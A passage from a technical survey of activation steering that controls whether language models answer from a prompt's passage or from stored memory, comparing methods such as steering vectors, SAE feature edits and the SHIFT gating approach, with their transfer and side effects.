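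This seems to contradict the colour results, where an average direction did work, but differences between the tests could explain this. Joswin and colleagues made their edit in the layer where the hinted answer overtakes the correct one. The vector for one question may therefore contain the hinted letter, such as B, which averaging over questions would cancel out. They also added the average once, in one layer, whereas the colour experiment needed several times the average difference or swaps in eight layers.

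The effect of authority also depends on how the prompt expresses it. In the colour task, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved Qwen's answers by only about 1 point. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed. Joswin and colleagues point out that this work put the authority before the question, while their own put it after. When two documents disagreed, most of the 13 models tested in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) favoured claims from governments and newspapers over claims from individuals. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

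Factors unrelated to stated authority also affect whether a model answers from its prompt or from memory. Across 31 models, *Memory vs. Context?* found that larger models tended to rely more on memory. Expanding a one-sentence false claim into a coherent passage made the answer from the prompt more likely in every model, typically by 19 percentage points. In Qwen3-14B, replacing a question-and-answer format with a sentence beginning "Of course" changed the probability of the answer from memory by 95 percentage points.

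Researchers could run a separate interchange test for each of these influences. For instance, they could keep the claim and its authority fixed, vary the format of the question, and swap coordinates between the two versions. If one direction closed most of the gap for format, passage length and authority alike, that would be much stronger evidence for a single switch than any result for authority alone.

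## Testing whether a control works on other facts, tasks and models

A control can be useful even if the unedited model doesn't rely on it, but only if it still works on prompts unlike the ones researchers used to build it. Tests of this differ in how much they change:

| What changes | Example | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | From the capital of France to the capital of Japan | The control doesn't just favour particular answers |
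| The wording | From a one-sentence false claim to a full paragraph | It doesn't depend on one phrasing or length |
| The relation | From capitals to athletes' sports | It doesn't just favour one type of answer, such as cities |
| The dataset | From NQ-Swap to MacNoise | It doesn't depend on the quirks of one test set |
| The task | From false passages to long conversations | It affects the use of the prompt more generally |
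| The model | From Llama to Gemma | The method works again, or, if researchers reuse the old vector, the vector itself carries over |

In an early study of steering, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that a vector's effect could vary widely between inputs, and that some vectors stopped working after a reasonable change to the prompt. In Raj's 2026 tests, however, the effects of steering carried over closely to new questions on the same behaviour. Lou and colleagues, who cite the brittleness that Tan and colleagues found, ran the broadest tests on the choice between prompt and memory.

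### New facts, wording and relations

Lou and colleagues tested their vector on NQ-Swap questions that they hadn't used to compute it, so their main results already cover new facts. The vector also worked on both easy and hard questions. When they steered Llama toward memory, the share of answers that came from memory rose from 42.6 to 62.4 percent on easy questions and from 12.4 to 49.8 percent on hard ones.

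Lou and colleagues varied the wording using ParaConflict, which has a short and a long version of each false claim. For example, the short version of one claim states that Michael Jordan plays football, and the long version is a paragraph about his football career that mentions sports publications and community events. A vector computed from the short versions also changed whether the models answered the long versions from the prompt or from memory, in most categories of fact and in all four models.

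They then computed separate vectors for six relations in CounterFact: citizenship, manufacturer, occupation, religion, sport and original broadcaster. Each vector also worked on the other relations. A citizenship vector that only made country names more likely wouldn't change answers about sports, so the vectors must do more than favor one type of answer.

A vector that transfers between relations could still be sensitive to context in general. For every relation, one prompt has a false statement before the sentence to complete and the other has no statement, so a vector that only encoded whether a statement was present could also transfer.

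### From NQ-Swap to other test sets

For a harder test, the researchers computed a vector and chose its strength on NQ-Swap, then used both unchanged on four other datasets. The table gives the percentage of outputs with only the wanted answer, before and after steering:

| Dataset and direction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise, toward memory | 46.2 → 60.0 | 50.4 → 56.4 | 45.5 → 77.6 | 51.0 → 61.6 |
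| ParaConflict, toward memory | 15.8 → 83.9 | 2.4 → 27.4 | 27.6 → 92.8 | 3.4 → 21.4 |
| CounterFact, toward memory | 35.7 → 38.9 | 26.3 → 39.8 | 48.0 → 76.8 | 32.4 → 45.5 |
| MemoTrap, toward memory | 66.7 → 75.4 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 76.1 → 78.8 | 70.3 → 83.5 |
| MacNoise, toward context | 27.0 → 34.1 | 22.6 → 33.7 | 25.6 → 43.0 | 23.8 → 45.0 |
| ParaConflict, toward context | 81.4 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 96.5 | 70.4 → 92.8 | 92.9 → 94.7 |
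| CounterFact, toward context | 60.0 → 60.7 | 67.1 → 72.7 | 48.1 → 73.3 | 65.2 → 71.9 |
| MemoTrap, toward context | 30.0 → 53.3 | 5.3 → 13.4 | 16.2 → 20.2 | 27.5 → 48.4 |

All 32 rates rise, by between 0.7 and 68 percentage points. Good results on one dataset don't reliably predict good results on another, even within one model. In Llama, for example, steering toward memory is highly effective on ParaConflict but adds only 3 points on CounterFact.

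The length of the false text may explain part of that difference. ParaConflict surrounds the false claim with a paragraph, while CounterFact has one short statement. Much of the vector's effect toward memory seems to come from weakening the influence of any passage, which should matter more when the passage is longer. But length can't explain all of the difference, because the same kind of vector adds 29 points on CounterFact in Gemma.

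The rates in the paper's sensitivity table are higher than the Llama rates above in all eight comparisons. The selected strengths in that table differ between datasets, so its rates may be higher because it used strengths that suited each dataset, while the transfer results used the NQ-Swap strength.

### SAE features on longer false passages

The settings for sparse-autoencoder features can also fail on a new dataset. Zhang and colleagues took the features and strengths they had selected on NQ-Swap and MacNoise and used them on FaithEval, whose passages are written around a false answer instead of having one name replaced. They used the full dataset, including questions on which the unsteered model already followed the passage. These are the percentages of answers that matched the passage:

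| Method and source of settings | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 51.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| SpARE, NQ-Swap | 22.4 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| SpARE, MacNoise | 20.0 | 11.1 | 60.4 |
| Key Path Identification, NQ-Swap | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| Key Path Identification, MacNoise | 61.2 | 60.2 | 61.4 |

Key Path Identification adds 6 to 13 points, far less than on its original test sets, though those contained only questions on which the model had ignored the passage. SpARE makes both Llama models much worse. About half of their unsteered answers already matched the passage, so SpARE must have spoiled many of those.

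The paper doesn't explain the collapse. SpARE edits many more features and takes their target strengths from the prompts used to build it, so those targets may be wrong for passages written differently. The method doesn't fail in general, though, since SpARE with MacNoise settings works nearly as well as Key Path Identification in Gemma.

### Documents, conversations and rules

Lou and colleagues also used their NQ-Swap vector on seven tasks that resemble real applications. This time they steered only toward the prompt. The scores are percentages, before and after steering:

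| Task | What the prompt contains | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Documents that support a false answer | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | Web passages, some outdated or irrelevant | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | Long conversations between two people | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
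| LoCoMo-Plus | A conversation and a later, related message | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | Dated chats with a user | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval | Rules about format, length and wording | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | Rules about content, style and format | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

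Steering produces large gains on RGB, but RGB is the task most like NQ-Swap. The evaluators give credit for the false answer in the documents. In one example, steering changes the model's answer for the winner of the 2018 World Cup final from France to Germany, which counts as an improvement. It is only an improvement if the user asked for the documents' answer. In an example from *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, a document names David Nutter as a film's director, but the model has learned that it was Gus Trikonis. The right answer is Nutter if the question is "based on this document" and Trikonis if it is "based on your own knowledge". The vector that raises the RGB score would probably lower the score on a test that gave credit for true answers.

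On the other six tasks, half of the 24 gains are below 2 points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. A score of 34 percent on 500 questions, as in Llama's IFEval test, has a standard error of about 2 points, although running both versions on the same questions makes the comparison somewhat more precise. A control vector from a random split of the data produced about half of Llama's gain on CRAG, from 23.7 to 24.7 percent. However, no score fell, and Qwen's 17-point gain on LoCoMo-Plus is too large to dismiss as noise.

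### A choice of source or a pull toward the prompt

Lou and colleagues conclude that the vector represents a transferable preference for information in the prompt, and that its transfer reflects competition between sources. The memory and rule-following tasks support the first conclusion better than the second, because most of them don't involve two competing answers.

One LoCoMo question asks where a woman called Jolene went diving. The unsteered model answers vaguely, and the steered one names Phuket, which is in the conversation. The model has no stored fact about Jolene's trip, so steering can't have worked by suppressing one. Similarly, when an IFEval prompt asks for exactly four bullet points and a model writes ordinary prose, it has failed to follow an instruction rather than recalled a different fact.

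The researchers include such cases by defining conflict broadly, so that formatting habits or a likely continuation of the conversation can count as competing with the prompt. But they acknowledge that, except on RGB, a higher score doesn't show why the unsteered model was wrong. It may have relied on a stored fact, failed to find the relevant text, or reasoned badly. In one CRAG example, steering changes the model's answer for Lincoln's age at his inauguration from 51 to 52. The unsteered answer could have come from a wrong memory or a subtraction error.

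A general pull toward the prompt would explain why scores rise on all seven tasks and why the largest gains are on RGB, where following the documents is enough to get the right answer. One could test this by running the control vectors from true and irrelevant passages on the same tasks. If they raised the memory and rule-following scores as much as the original vector did, the gains would depend little on conflict.

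The paper's examples can't settle the question because the researchers picked them from outputs that steering had corrected. As a better test, they propose choosing 50 to 100 CRAG errors before looking at any steered outputs, labeling the likely cause of each, setting the steering strength on other data, and reporting the gains for each cause. The paper also doesn't explain why positive strengths steer toward memory in the main experiments but toward the documents in the RGB examples.

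### Larger models and other model families

In an appendix, Lou and colleagues tested four larger instruction-tuned models on NQ-Swap and MacNoise. In most cases, answers from memory became more common and contextual answers less common as the strength increased. This is evidence that the method isn't limited to models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. But a trend across strengths is weaker evidence than a score at a strength fixed in advance, and the appendix has no results for these models on the complex tasks.

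Each of the four main models also has its own vector, so success in all four shows that the method can be repeated but leaves open whether one model's vector would work in another. Minder and colleagues' learned direction did work in several versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but those versions share most of their weights. Models from different families can have residual streams of different widths and represent concepts along different directions, so researchers would first need to learn a mapping from one model to the other. Huang and colleagues (2025), whom Lou and colleagues cite, suggest that such a mapping is possible for some concepts.

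### Images in place of passages

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing or Knowing?*, adapted the one-dimensional control to models that take both images and text. The context is an image that contradicts ordinary knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert. They then ask the model what surrounds the tower. The right answer is desert if the model is told to consider only the image, and a city if it is told to ignore the image.

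Models often answer questions about altered images incorrectly, possibly because they fail to detect the unusual detail. To test this, the researchers trained a separate network to redraw ordinary images from a model's last-layer activations, then gave it activations for images of altered animals. The redrawn animals had the altered number of legs in 93 to 98 percent of cases, so the activations contained this information even though the models' answers rarely reflected it.

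The researchers repeated Minder and colleagues' steps in six models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 families. They trained a direction in each fine-tuned model, then set the coordinate along that direction in the original model, without the instruction.

The training questions covered only places, times and surroundings, while the test set also covered colour, size, count and weight. The table gives pair accuracy averaged over the five kinds of question and six models. An answer counts as correct if the model assigns it a higher probability than the alternative.

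| Condition | Pair accuracy with images (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model with the instruction | 14.7 |
| Original model, coordinate set along a random direction | 5.9 |
| Original model, coordinate set along the learned direction | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuned model with the instruction | 52.7 |

The learned direction improved every model, by 14 to 35 points. With only two candidate answers, however, a model choosing at random each time would get 25 percent of pairs right. The original models score below that because they tend to use the same source under both instructions. Under a stricter rule requiring the exact answer, steering reached 17.9 percent, compared with 8.2 percent for the instruction.

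The 5.9 percent for random directions shows that the improvement depends on the learned direction. Li and colleagues also interpret it as a sign that random edits disrupt the model, but it does not necessarily mean that. Without an instruction, the two prompts in a pair are identical, so an edit that had no effect would score zero.

The control is less effective on questions that require the model to count parts or infer from a picture of a balance which object is heavier. Minder and colleagues' control was similarly weak on arithmetic. In both cases, even if the model uses the right source, it can still fail to derive the answer from it.

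A simpler method also works on images. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) computes a difference in means from an altered image, such as a blue strawberry, with two different questions. One asks about most strawberries and the other about this one:

$$S^{l} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h^{l}_{i,\text{most}} - h^{l}_{i,\text{this}}\big)$$

Here $D$ is the number of examples and $h^l$ is the final token's activation in layer $l$. Both prompts contain the same image, so the vector can't simply encode whether context is present. Adding the vector steers the model toward its stored knowledge of strawberries, and a vector computed in the opposite direction steers it toward the image.

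### Passages that contradict each other

A control that steers toward the prompt doesn't specify which part of the prompt to use. If one passage gives London as the capital of France and another gives Lyon, both answers come from the prompt. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 5,781 sets of conflicting passages.

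In one study, models relied too heavily on whichever passage came first. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized passages about different people with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69 percent of the passages' measured influence on the summary. With about three passages per question, equal use would have given it about a third. Randomly reordering the passages didn't remove this preference.

The researchers built a vector to counter it. For each example, they recorded the model's activation with every passage separately and averaged the results to get a neutral centre, $\mu$. They then recorded the activation with all the passages together, $c$. The steering vector points from the combined activation toward the neutral centre, with both averaged over many examples:

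$$u = \frac{\bar\mu - \bar c}{\lVert \bar\mu - \bar c\rVert}$$

Suppose the activation is $(4, 0)$ for the first passage alone, $(0, 4)$ for the second alone and $(3, 1)$ for both. The neutral centre is $(2, 2)$, so the vector points along $(-1, 1)$, away from the first passage and toward the second.

Yang and colleagues compared this vector with one that increases reliance on context as a whole. They tested both on three kinds of question with a single correct answer: some passages are false, the passages were true at different times, or the contradiction appears only after reasoning across passages. The figures are accuracy in percent, with the balancing vector added at every generated token:

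| Model and type of conflict | Unsteered | General context vector | Balancing vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, false passages | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, different times | 19.5 | 34.7 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 24.8 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, false passages | 51.8 | 52.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, different times | 63.2 | 65.5 | 64.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, reasoning | 35.7 | 42.1 | 45.7 |

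The general vector helps in every row, so using the context more is worthwhile even when the passages disagree. The balancing vector does better than the general one in five of the six rows. But balancing gives a false passage as much weight as an accurate one, so it isn't a way to find the truth. The steered Llama is still wrong almost two-thirds of the time on questions with false passages.

### Why added vectors transfer better than swapped coordinates

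Lou and colleagues' vector transfers widely, which seems to conflict with the interchange tests in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* In those tests, a direction from colour questions closed only 9 percent of the authority gap on questions about materials. Both results can be correct, partly because adding a vector is easier to pass as a test than an interchange.

Suppose the direction from the first task, $s_A$, and the direction that matters on the second, $s_B$, have a cosine similarity of $k$. Two matched prompts from the second task differ by $D s_B$. Swapping their coordinates along $s_A$ changes the activation by

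$$\big(s_A \cdot D s_B\big)\,s_A = Dk\,s_A$$

The part of this change that lies along $s_B$ has size $Dk^2$, so if $k$ is 0.4, the swap makes only 16 percent of the natural change along $s_B$. Adding a vector of length $L$ along $s_A$ at strength $\alpha$ makes a change of $\alpha L k$ along $s_B$, and the experimenter can raise $\alpha$ until this is large enough. With the same $k$, making the full change requires $\alpha L = 2.5D$. A partly shared direction can therefore work well when added and badly when swapped, although the larger edit also moves the activation further in directions unrelated to the second task.

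Another difference is that Lou and colleagues' vector includes a general sensitivity to context, which could apply to almost any task. The authority vector lacks most of this sensitivity because all the prompts used to build it contain a claim. The authority vector did transfer between different signs of authority when the task stayed the same.

The two experiments measure different outcomes. Lou and colleagues count how often an edit produces the wanted answer. The interchange test measures how much of one natural influence, stated authority, passes through a direction. A vector could change many answers while carrying little of that influence.

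The change of task may not be the only cause of the weak transfer in the interchange test. The researchers computed the colour and material directions from different sets of prompts. They also tested the colour direction on the subjects they had used to compute it, which could have improved its results on the colour task. They note that the model might have one shared, non-linear representation of authority that appears as a different direction in each task. Running both kinds of edit with the same vectors, prompts and layers would show how much of the disagreement comes from the edit itself.

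## Measuring side effects and limiting when the control acts

Steering can make a model answer from the intended source more often and still make it less accurate overall. Most of the scores so far count only answers from the intended source, so they don't show which good answers steering ruined. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions from the intended source before steering and 55 afterwards. Steering may have switched 15 answers to that source and kept all 40, or switched 35 and lost 20 of the original 40.

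To tell these cases apart, a test of a control should measure:

- accuracy without a conflict, when the prompt has no passage or has one that agrees with the model's memory
- retention, the share of answers already from the wanted source that stay the same after steering
- fluency, since a strong edit can make perplexity jump
- unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic and general knowledge
- answers that match neither source, which can mean that the model has lost the ability to answer

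### Questions without a conflict

Lou and colleagues tested their vector on questions without a conflicting context, using the same vector and strengths as in their transfer tests. The unsteered model gets every question right, because the researchers kept only questions that it can answer from memory. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Steered toward memory | Steered toward context |
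|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | 80.8 | 86.7 |
| MemoTrap | 84.2 | 91.1 |
| CounterFact | 88.8 | 91.7 |
| ParaConflict | 98.0 | 85.5 |

On MacNoise, steering toward memory ruins almost a fifth of the answers, even though the model is already answering from memory. This is probably because the vector overshoots. In the invented example with three numbers, the average activation for a question alone was $(4, 0, 3)$ and the vector toward memory was $(3, -6, 0)$. Adding them gives $(7, -6, 3)$, which is unlike the average for either kind of prompt.

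The paper says that steering toward context does more damage than steering toward memory on some datasets, but in these results that is true only of ParaConflict. Steering toward memory does more damage on the other three datasets.

This test can show only losses because it leaves out questions the unsteered model gets wrong. Some of the lost answers may also have been so fragile that any edit of that size would change them. Repeating the test on the same questions with the control vector from a random split of the data would show how many.

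Zhang and colleagues tested SpARE and Key Path Identification, the two methods that edit sparse-autoencoder features, on prompts whose passages agree with the model's memory. Both methods were steering toward context. The right answer is the same whichever source the model uses, so a wrong answer can't be the result of choosing the other source. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test set | Unsteered | SpARE | Key Path Identification |
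|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 99.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 99.0 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 100.0 | 76.8 | 99.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MacNoise | 99.3 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MacNoise | 100.0 | 82.0 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise | 99.5 | 95.3 | 95.5 |

On average, SpARE loses about 15 percentage points and Key Path Identification loses 3. Key Path Identification also switches more answers than SpARE on the conflict questions in all six cases, so weaker steering doesn't explain its smaller loss. SpARE loses the least in Gemma on MacNoise, where it also switches the fewest answers.

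The comparison may still favour Key Path Identification somewhat. Zhang and colleagues sometimes rejected its most effective strength because it did worse in these checks for side effects. They describe tuning SpARE's strength but don't mention taking side effects into account.

### Keeping answers that were already from the wanted source

Zhao and colleagues measured retention under conflict when they steered models toward the source the models were already using. For either source,

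$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{answers from the source both before and after steering}}{\text{answers from the source before steering}}$$

A harmless control would score 100 percent on this test. SpARE beat the other activation edits and retained answers about as well as worked examples in the prompt did. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SpARE makes few unnecessary changes.

That seems inconsistent with the 15 points that SpARE lost in Zhang and colleagues' test, but the prompts may explain the difference. Every prompt in Zhao and colleagues' retention test contains a conflict, and so does every prompt that SpARE uses to set its target strengths. Zhang and colleagues' prompts contain no conflict, so the model's features may have different strengths on them, and SpARE's targets may not be suitable. Good retention on prompts with a conflict is therefore weak evidence that a control is safe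 to leave on for ordinary questions.

### Unrelated abilities

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the two methods damage abilities unrelated to the source of an answer. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. When they edited only the last token of the prompt, as in their main experiments, neither method lowered an MMLU score by more than 0.7 points. GSM8K scores fell further. They then repeated MMLU with the edit at every token.

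| Model and source of settings | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, SpARE | GSM8K, Key Path | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, SpARE at all tokens | MMLU, Key Path at all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 38.2 | 32.0 | 33.0 | 64.1 | 24.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 40.9 | 36.7 | 38.8 | 64.4 | 26.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 62.6 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 69.6 | 23.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, MacNoise | 38.2 | 33.1 | 35.7 | 64.1 | 24.2 | 63.3 |
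| Llama-3.1-8B, MacNoise | 40.9 | 37.8 | 37.8 | 64.4 | 30.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise | 62.6 | 53.0 | 61.0 | 69.6 | 23.0 | 67.1 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25 percent. With SpARE applied at every token, the models score little better than that, and Zhang and colleagues report that the models write fragments of web addresses. Key Path Identification lowers scores much less, but Gemma still loses 9 points with the NQ-Swap settings, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the side effects as small.

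The GSM8K results matter more for normal use because they come from the same last-token edit used to control the source. SpARE lowers the score by 3 to 10 points and Key Path Identification by 1 to 5. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the smallest losses could be chance. MMLU probably doesn't show this damage because it only requires choosing a letter. One bad step in a written calculation can spoil the rest, so a control that passes a multiple-choice test could still harm longer answers.

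### Answers that match neither source

Answers from the prompt can fall without an equal rise in answers from memory. The removal-only version of SpARE, for example, scored zero for both sources, but checking only whether the model had stopped repeating the passage would have made it look like a complete success.

Researchers can detect the problem with the four labels that Lou and colleagues give to outputs, if they report all four before and after steering. Lou and colleagues' main results give only the rates for a single source, so an output that mentions both answers counts the same as nonsense, although a reader may find it useful if it explains the disagreement. They acknowledge that their scores may miss hedging, partial agreement and answers that combine the two sources.

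### When a control lowers total accuracy

The cost of these side effects depends on how often conflicts occur. Let $p$ be the share of questions with a conflict, $r$ the share of those that the control changes from wrong to right, and $d$ the share of the remaining questions that it changes from right to wrong. If it changes no other answer's correctness, total accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

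Suppose 5 percent of questions involve a conflict, and the control corrects the answers to 30 percent of those but makes the answers to 10 percent of the rest wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, it corrects 15 of the 50 that involve a conflict and gets 95 of the other 950 wrong that were right before. The model gives 80 fewer correct answers, so accuracy falls by 8 percentage points, even though a test made up only of conflicts would show a gain of 30 points.

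The control breaks even when $p = d/(r+d)$, which is 25 percent in this example. If only 5 percent of questions involve a conflict, $d$ must be below 1.6 percent for the control to help.

Zhang and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how often a model must ignore the passage for real controls to help overall. On prompts where the model had ignored the passage, SpARE raised the share of contextual answers by 55 points and Key Path Identification raised it by 65. On prompts without a conflict, they lost 14.7 and 3.0 points, respectively. If every question belonged to one of these two groups and the passages were always right, SpARE would help overall only if the model ignored the passage on more than 21 percent of questions. For Key Path Identification, the threshold would be about 4 percent. A modest reduction in side effects can therefore matter more than a large increase in switched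 answers.

### Acting only when there is a conflict

A detector could limit side effects by estimating from the model's activations whether the passage contradicts the model's memory, and turning on the steering only if it does. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the classifiers they trained to detect conflicts in this way. Gao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, also found that a linear classifier can tell a model's states under conflict from its states under agreement.

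If the detector recognises a share $t$ of the conflicts and gives a false alarm on a share $f$ of the other questions, the change in accuracy becomes

$$\Delta = p\,t\,r - (1-p)\,f\,d$$

On the same 1,000 questions, adding a detector that catches 80 percent of conflicts and gives false alarms on 10 percent of the other questions would reduce the number of repaired answers from 15 to 12 and the number of broken answers from 95 to 9.5. The net result would change from a loss of 80 correct answers to a gain of 2.5. The gain is small because ordinary questions are so much more common than conflicts that false alarms cancel most of the repairs. Halving the false alarms would raise the gain to about 7 answers, whereas catching every conflict would raise it to 5.5.

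The detector also has to finish before the edit. If a conflict is clearest in layer 15 but the steering vector is applied in layer 10, the model would have to process the prompt once to detect the conflict and again to steer. Detecting the conflict in a layer just before the edited one avoids the second run.

Some of the controls described earlier, including SpARE and setting a coordinate, adjust the size of the edit to the prompt. They base the size on how far the activation is from a target, but an ordinary question can produce an activation far from that target without needing any change. SpARE's losses on prompts without a conflict suggest that this happens often.

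### A conflict does not show which source is correct

Even a perfect conflict detector would not determine whether to steer the model toward the prompt or toward its memory. Suppose a model's answer from memory names one person as a country's president, and a passage in the prompt names another. The passage may report a recent election, or it may be false. The detector is trained only to recognise that the passage and the model's memory disagree, which they do in both cases.

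Suppose the passage is correct in 30 of the 50 conflicts and memory is correct in the other 20. A control that always followed the passage when it detected a conflict would be right at most 30 times, and one that always followed memory at most 20 times. To do better, the system needs other information, such as the passage's date, how reliable its publisher is, or whether other documents agree with it.

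A user may want the answer from a source that is incorrect, for example when asking what an article claims. Zhang and colleagues state that their experiments assume the model should follow the retrieved evidence. Zhao and colleagues add that the choice between the prompt and memory may not be binary and might require another model as a critic.

### SHIFT, a gate trained on which source was right

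Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Shift*, tried to learn both when to intervene and in which direction. Their method, SHIFT, puts a small gate in every layer rather than adding a vector. The gate strengthens or weakens the MLP's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. Earlier studies linked MLPs to stored facts, so changing their contribution is a plausible way to change how much the model uses its memory.

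Each gate reads the residual stream $\tilde h_i^{\,l}$ of the current token just before the MLP step and turns it into one number between 0 and 2. Leaving out the usual rescaling of the MLP's input, the calculation is

$$g_i^{\,l} = 2\,\sigma\big(w_l\cdot \tilde h_i^{\,l} + b_l\big), \qquad h_i^{\,l+1} = \tilde h_i^{\,l} + g_i^{\,l}\,\mathrm{MLP}^l\big(\tilde h_i^{\,l}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the expression in brackets is 0, $g$ is 1 and the model runs as usual. Raising the expression to 1.1 makes $g$ about 1.5, so the MLP's output grows by half, and lowering it to −1.1 makes $g$ about 0.5, so the output shrinks by half. All gates start at 1, so the model is unchanged before training.

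Training adjusts only $w_l$ and $b_l$. In Llama-3.1-8B, these are 4,097 numbers in each of 32 layers, or about 131,000 in total, equal to 0.0016 percent of the model's parameter count.

To create the training examples, the researchers asked the model each question five times without a passage and kept questions for which at least three answers agreed. If the agreed answer was correct, they added a retrieved passage on a similar subject that didn't contain the answer, and trained the gates to preserve the answer from memory. If it was wrong, they added a passage that supported the correct answer, and trained the gates to let the passage override memory. The training set for Qwen3-8B had about 7,000 examples of each kind.

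Reinforcement learning trains the gates. For each prompt, the model writes four answers, which earn points for using the required format and for matching the correct answer. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the average of the four. One penalty pulls the gated model back toward the original, and another pulls the gates back toward 1.

### Results for SHIFT

The clearest evidence comes from a later version of the paper, which renames the method SPARK and groups the test questions by which source was right. The scores below are Qwen3-8B's average F1 over six question-answering datasets. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

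| Which source is right | Without gates | With gates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the passage and memory | 84.8 | 85.5 | +0.7 |
| Only memory | 40.5 | 52.0 | +11.5 |
| Only the passage | 66.1 | 66.1 | 0.0 |

The gates improve the model's resistance to unhelpful passages by 8 to 14 points on every dataset. On average, they do this without reducing its use of good passages or harming its answers when both sources agree. The fixed vectors and features described above did not achieve this. However, the gates don't help when the model's memory is wrong, although half of the training examples covered that case. Even on questions the model can answer correctly from memory, it still scores only 52 with the gates.

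General knowledge is mostly unaffected. Across six Qwen and Llama models, changes in MMLU scores ranged from −1.2 to +0.3 points with five worked examples in the prompt. In the earlier version of the paper, all six scores fell by less than 1 point. Neither version reports a test like GSM8K, where the feature edits did more damage.

On the six datasets as a whole, exact match changes by −0.1 to +2.3 points for Qwen3-8B and rises by 3 to 14 points for Qwen3-0.6B. Some of this improvement may come from learning the required answer format. On real search questions, gates raised exact match in Llama-3.2-3B from 53.4 to 56.8 percent, but the share of outputs containing the correct answer fell from 66.9 to 65.1 percent, so the model's answers were better formatted but slightly less often correct.

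The gain also depends heavily on how the gates are trained. On the same search questions, 67.4 percent of Qwen3-8B's outputs contained the correct answer without gates, and 70.2 percent did with gates trained with rewards. Training the gates to copy the correct answers instead gave 66.4 percent. Removing either the reward for correct answers or the penalty that keeps gates near 1 gave about 67.7 percent, almost the same as having no gates.

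### What the gates recognise

A gate cannot check which source is correct, so it must rely on activation patterns that tended to accompany a correct passage or a correct memory during training. Li and colleagues recorded the gate values on 1,200 questions and trained a classifier to predict from them which source was right. The classifier's AUROC was 71 percent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The earlier version of the paper reports 83 percent for a test it describes in the same way. The gate values therefore carry some information about which source is right, but far from enough to identify it reliably.

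A gate trained on this data could do well without detecting whether a passage is true. The misleading passages don't contain the model's remembered answer, but the selection rule doesn't require them to state a false one, so many may not answer the question at all. The gate could then rely on the passage when it contains a suitable answer and on memory when it doesn't.

In one example, the gated model does reject a passage's false claim that Mike Pompeo was the US National Security Advisor from 2018 to 2019. The model without gates repeats the claim, while the gated model correctly answers John Bolton and says that the passage conflicts with well-established knowledge. But the researchers chose this example, and results on ConFiQA suggest that the gates don't reliably protect correct memories from false passages. ConFiQA gives credit for following the passage when it conflicts with memory,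 so a model with reliable gates should do badly on it. SHIFT does well, and it outperforms a conventionally fine-tuned version of the same model on the multi-step questions.

A better test would pair each question with three passages of similar length and style: one with the correct answer, one with a believable false answer, and one with no answer. If the gates responded the same way to both passages that give an answer, they would be detecting whether a passage answers the question. The test should also include facts that changed after the model's training, because a model can give an outdated answer with as much confidence as a current one.

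## Comparing activation control with prompting, decoding changes and fine-tuning

People can make a model answer from the passage or from its memory without editing its activations. A user can reword the prompt, a program can change how the model picks each word, and a developer can retrain the weights. Steering is worth its extra complexity only if it does something better or more efficiently than these methods.

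### Changing the prompt

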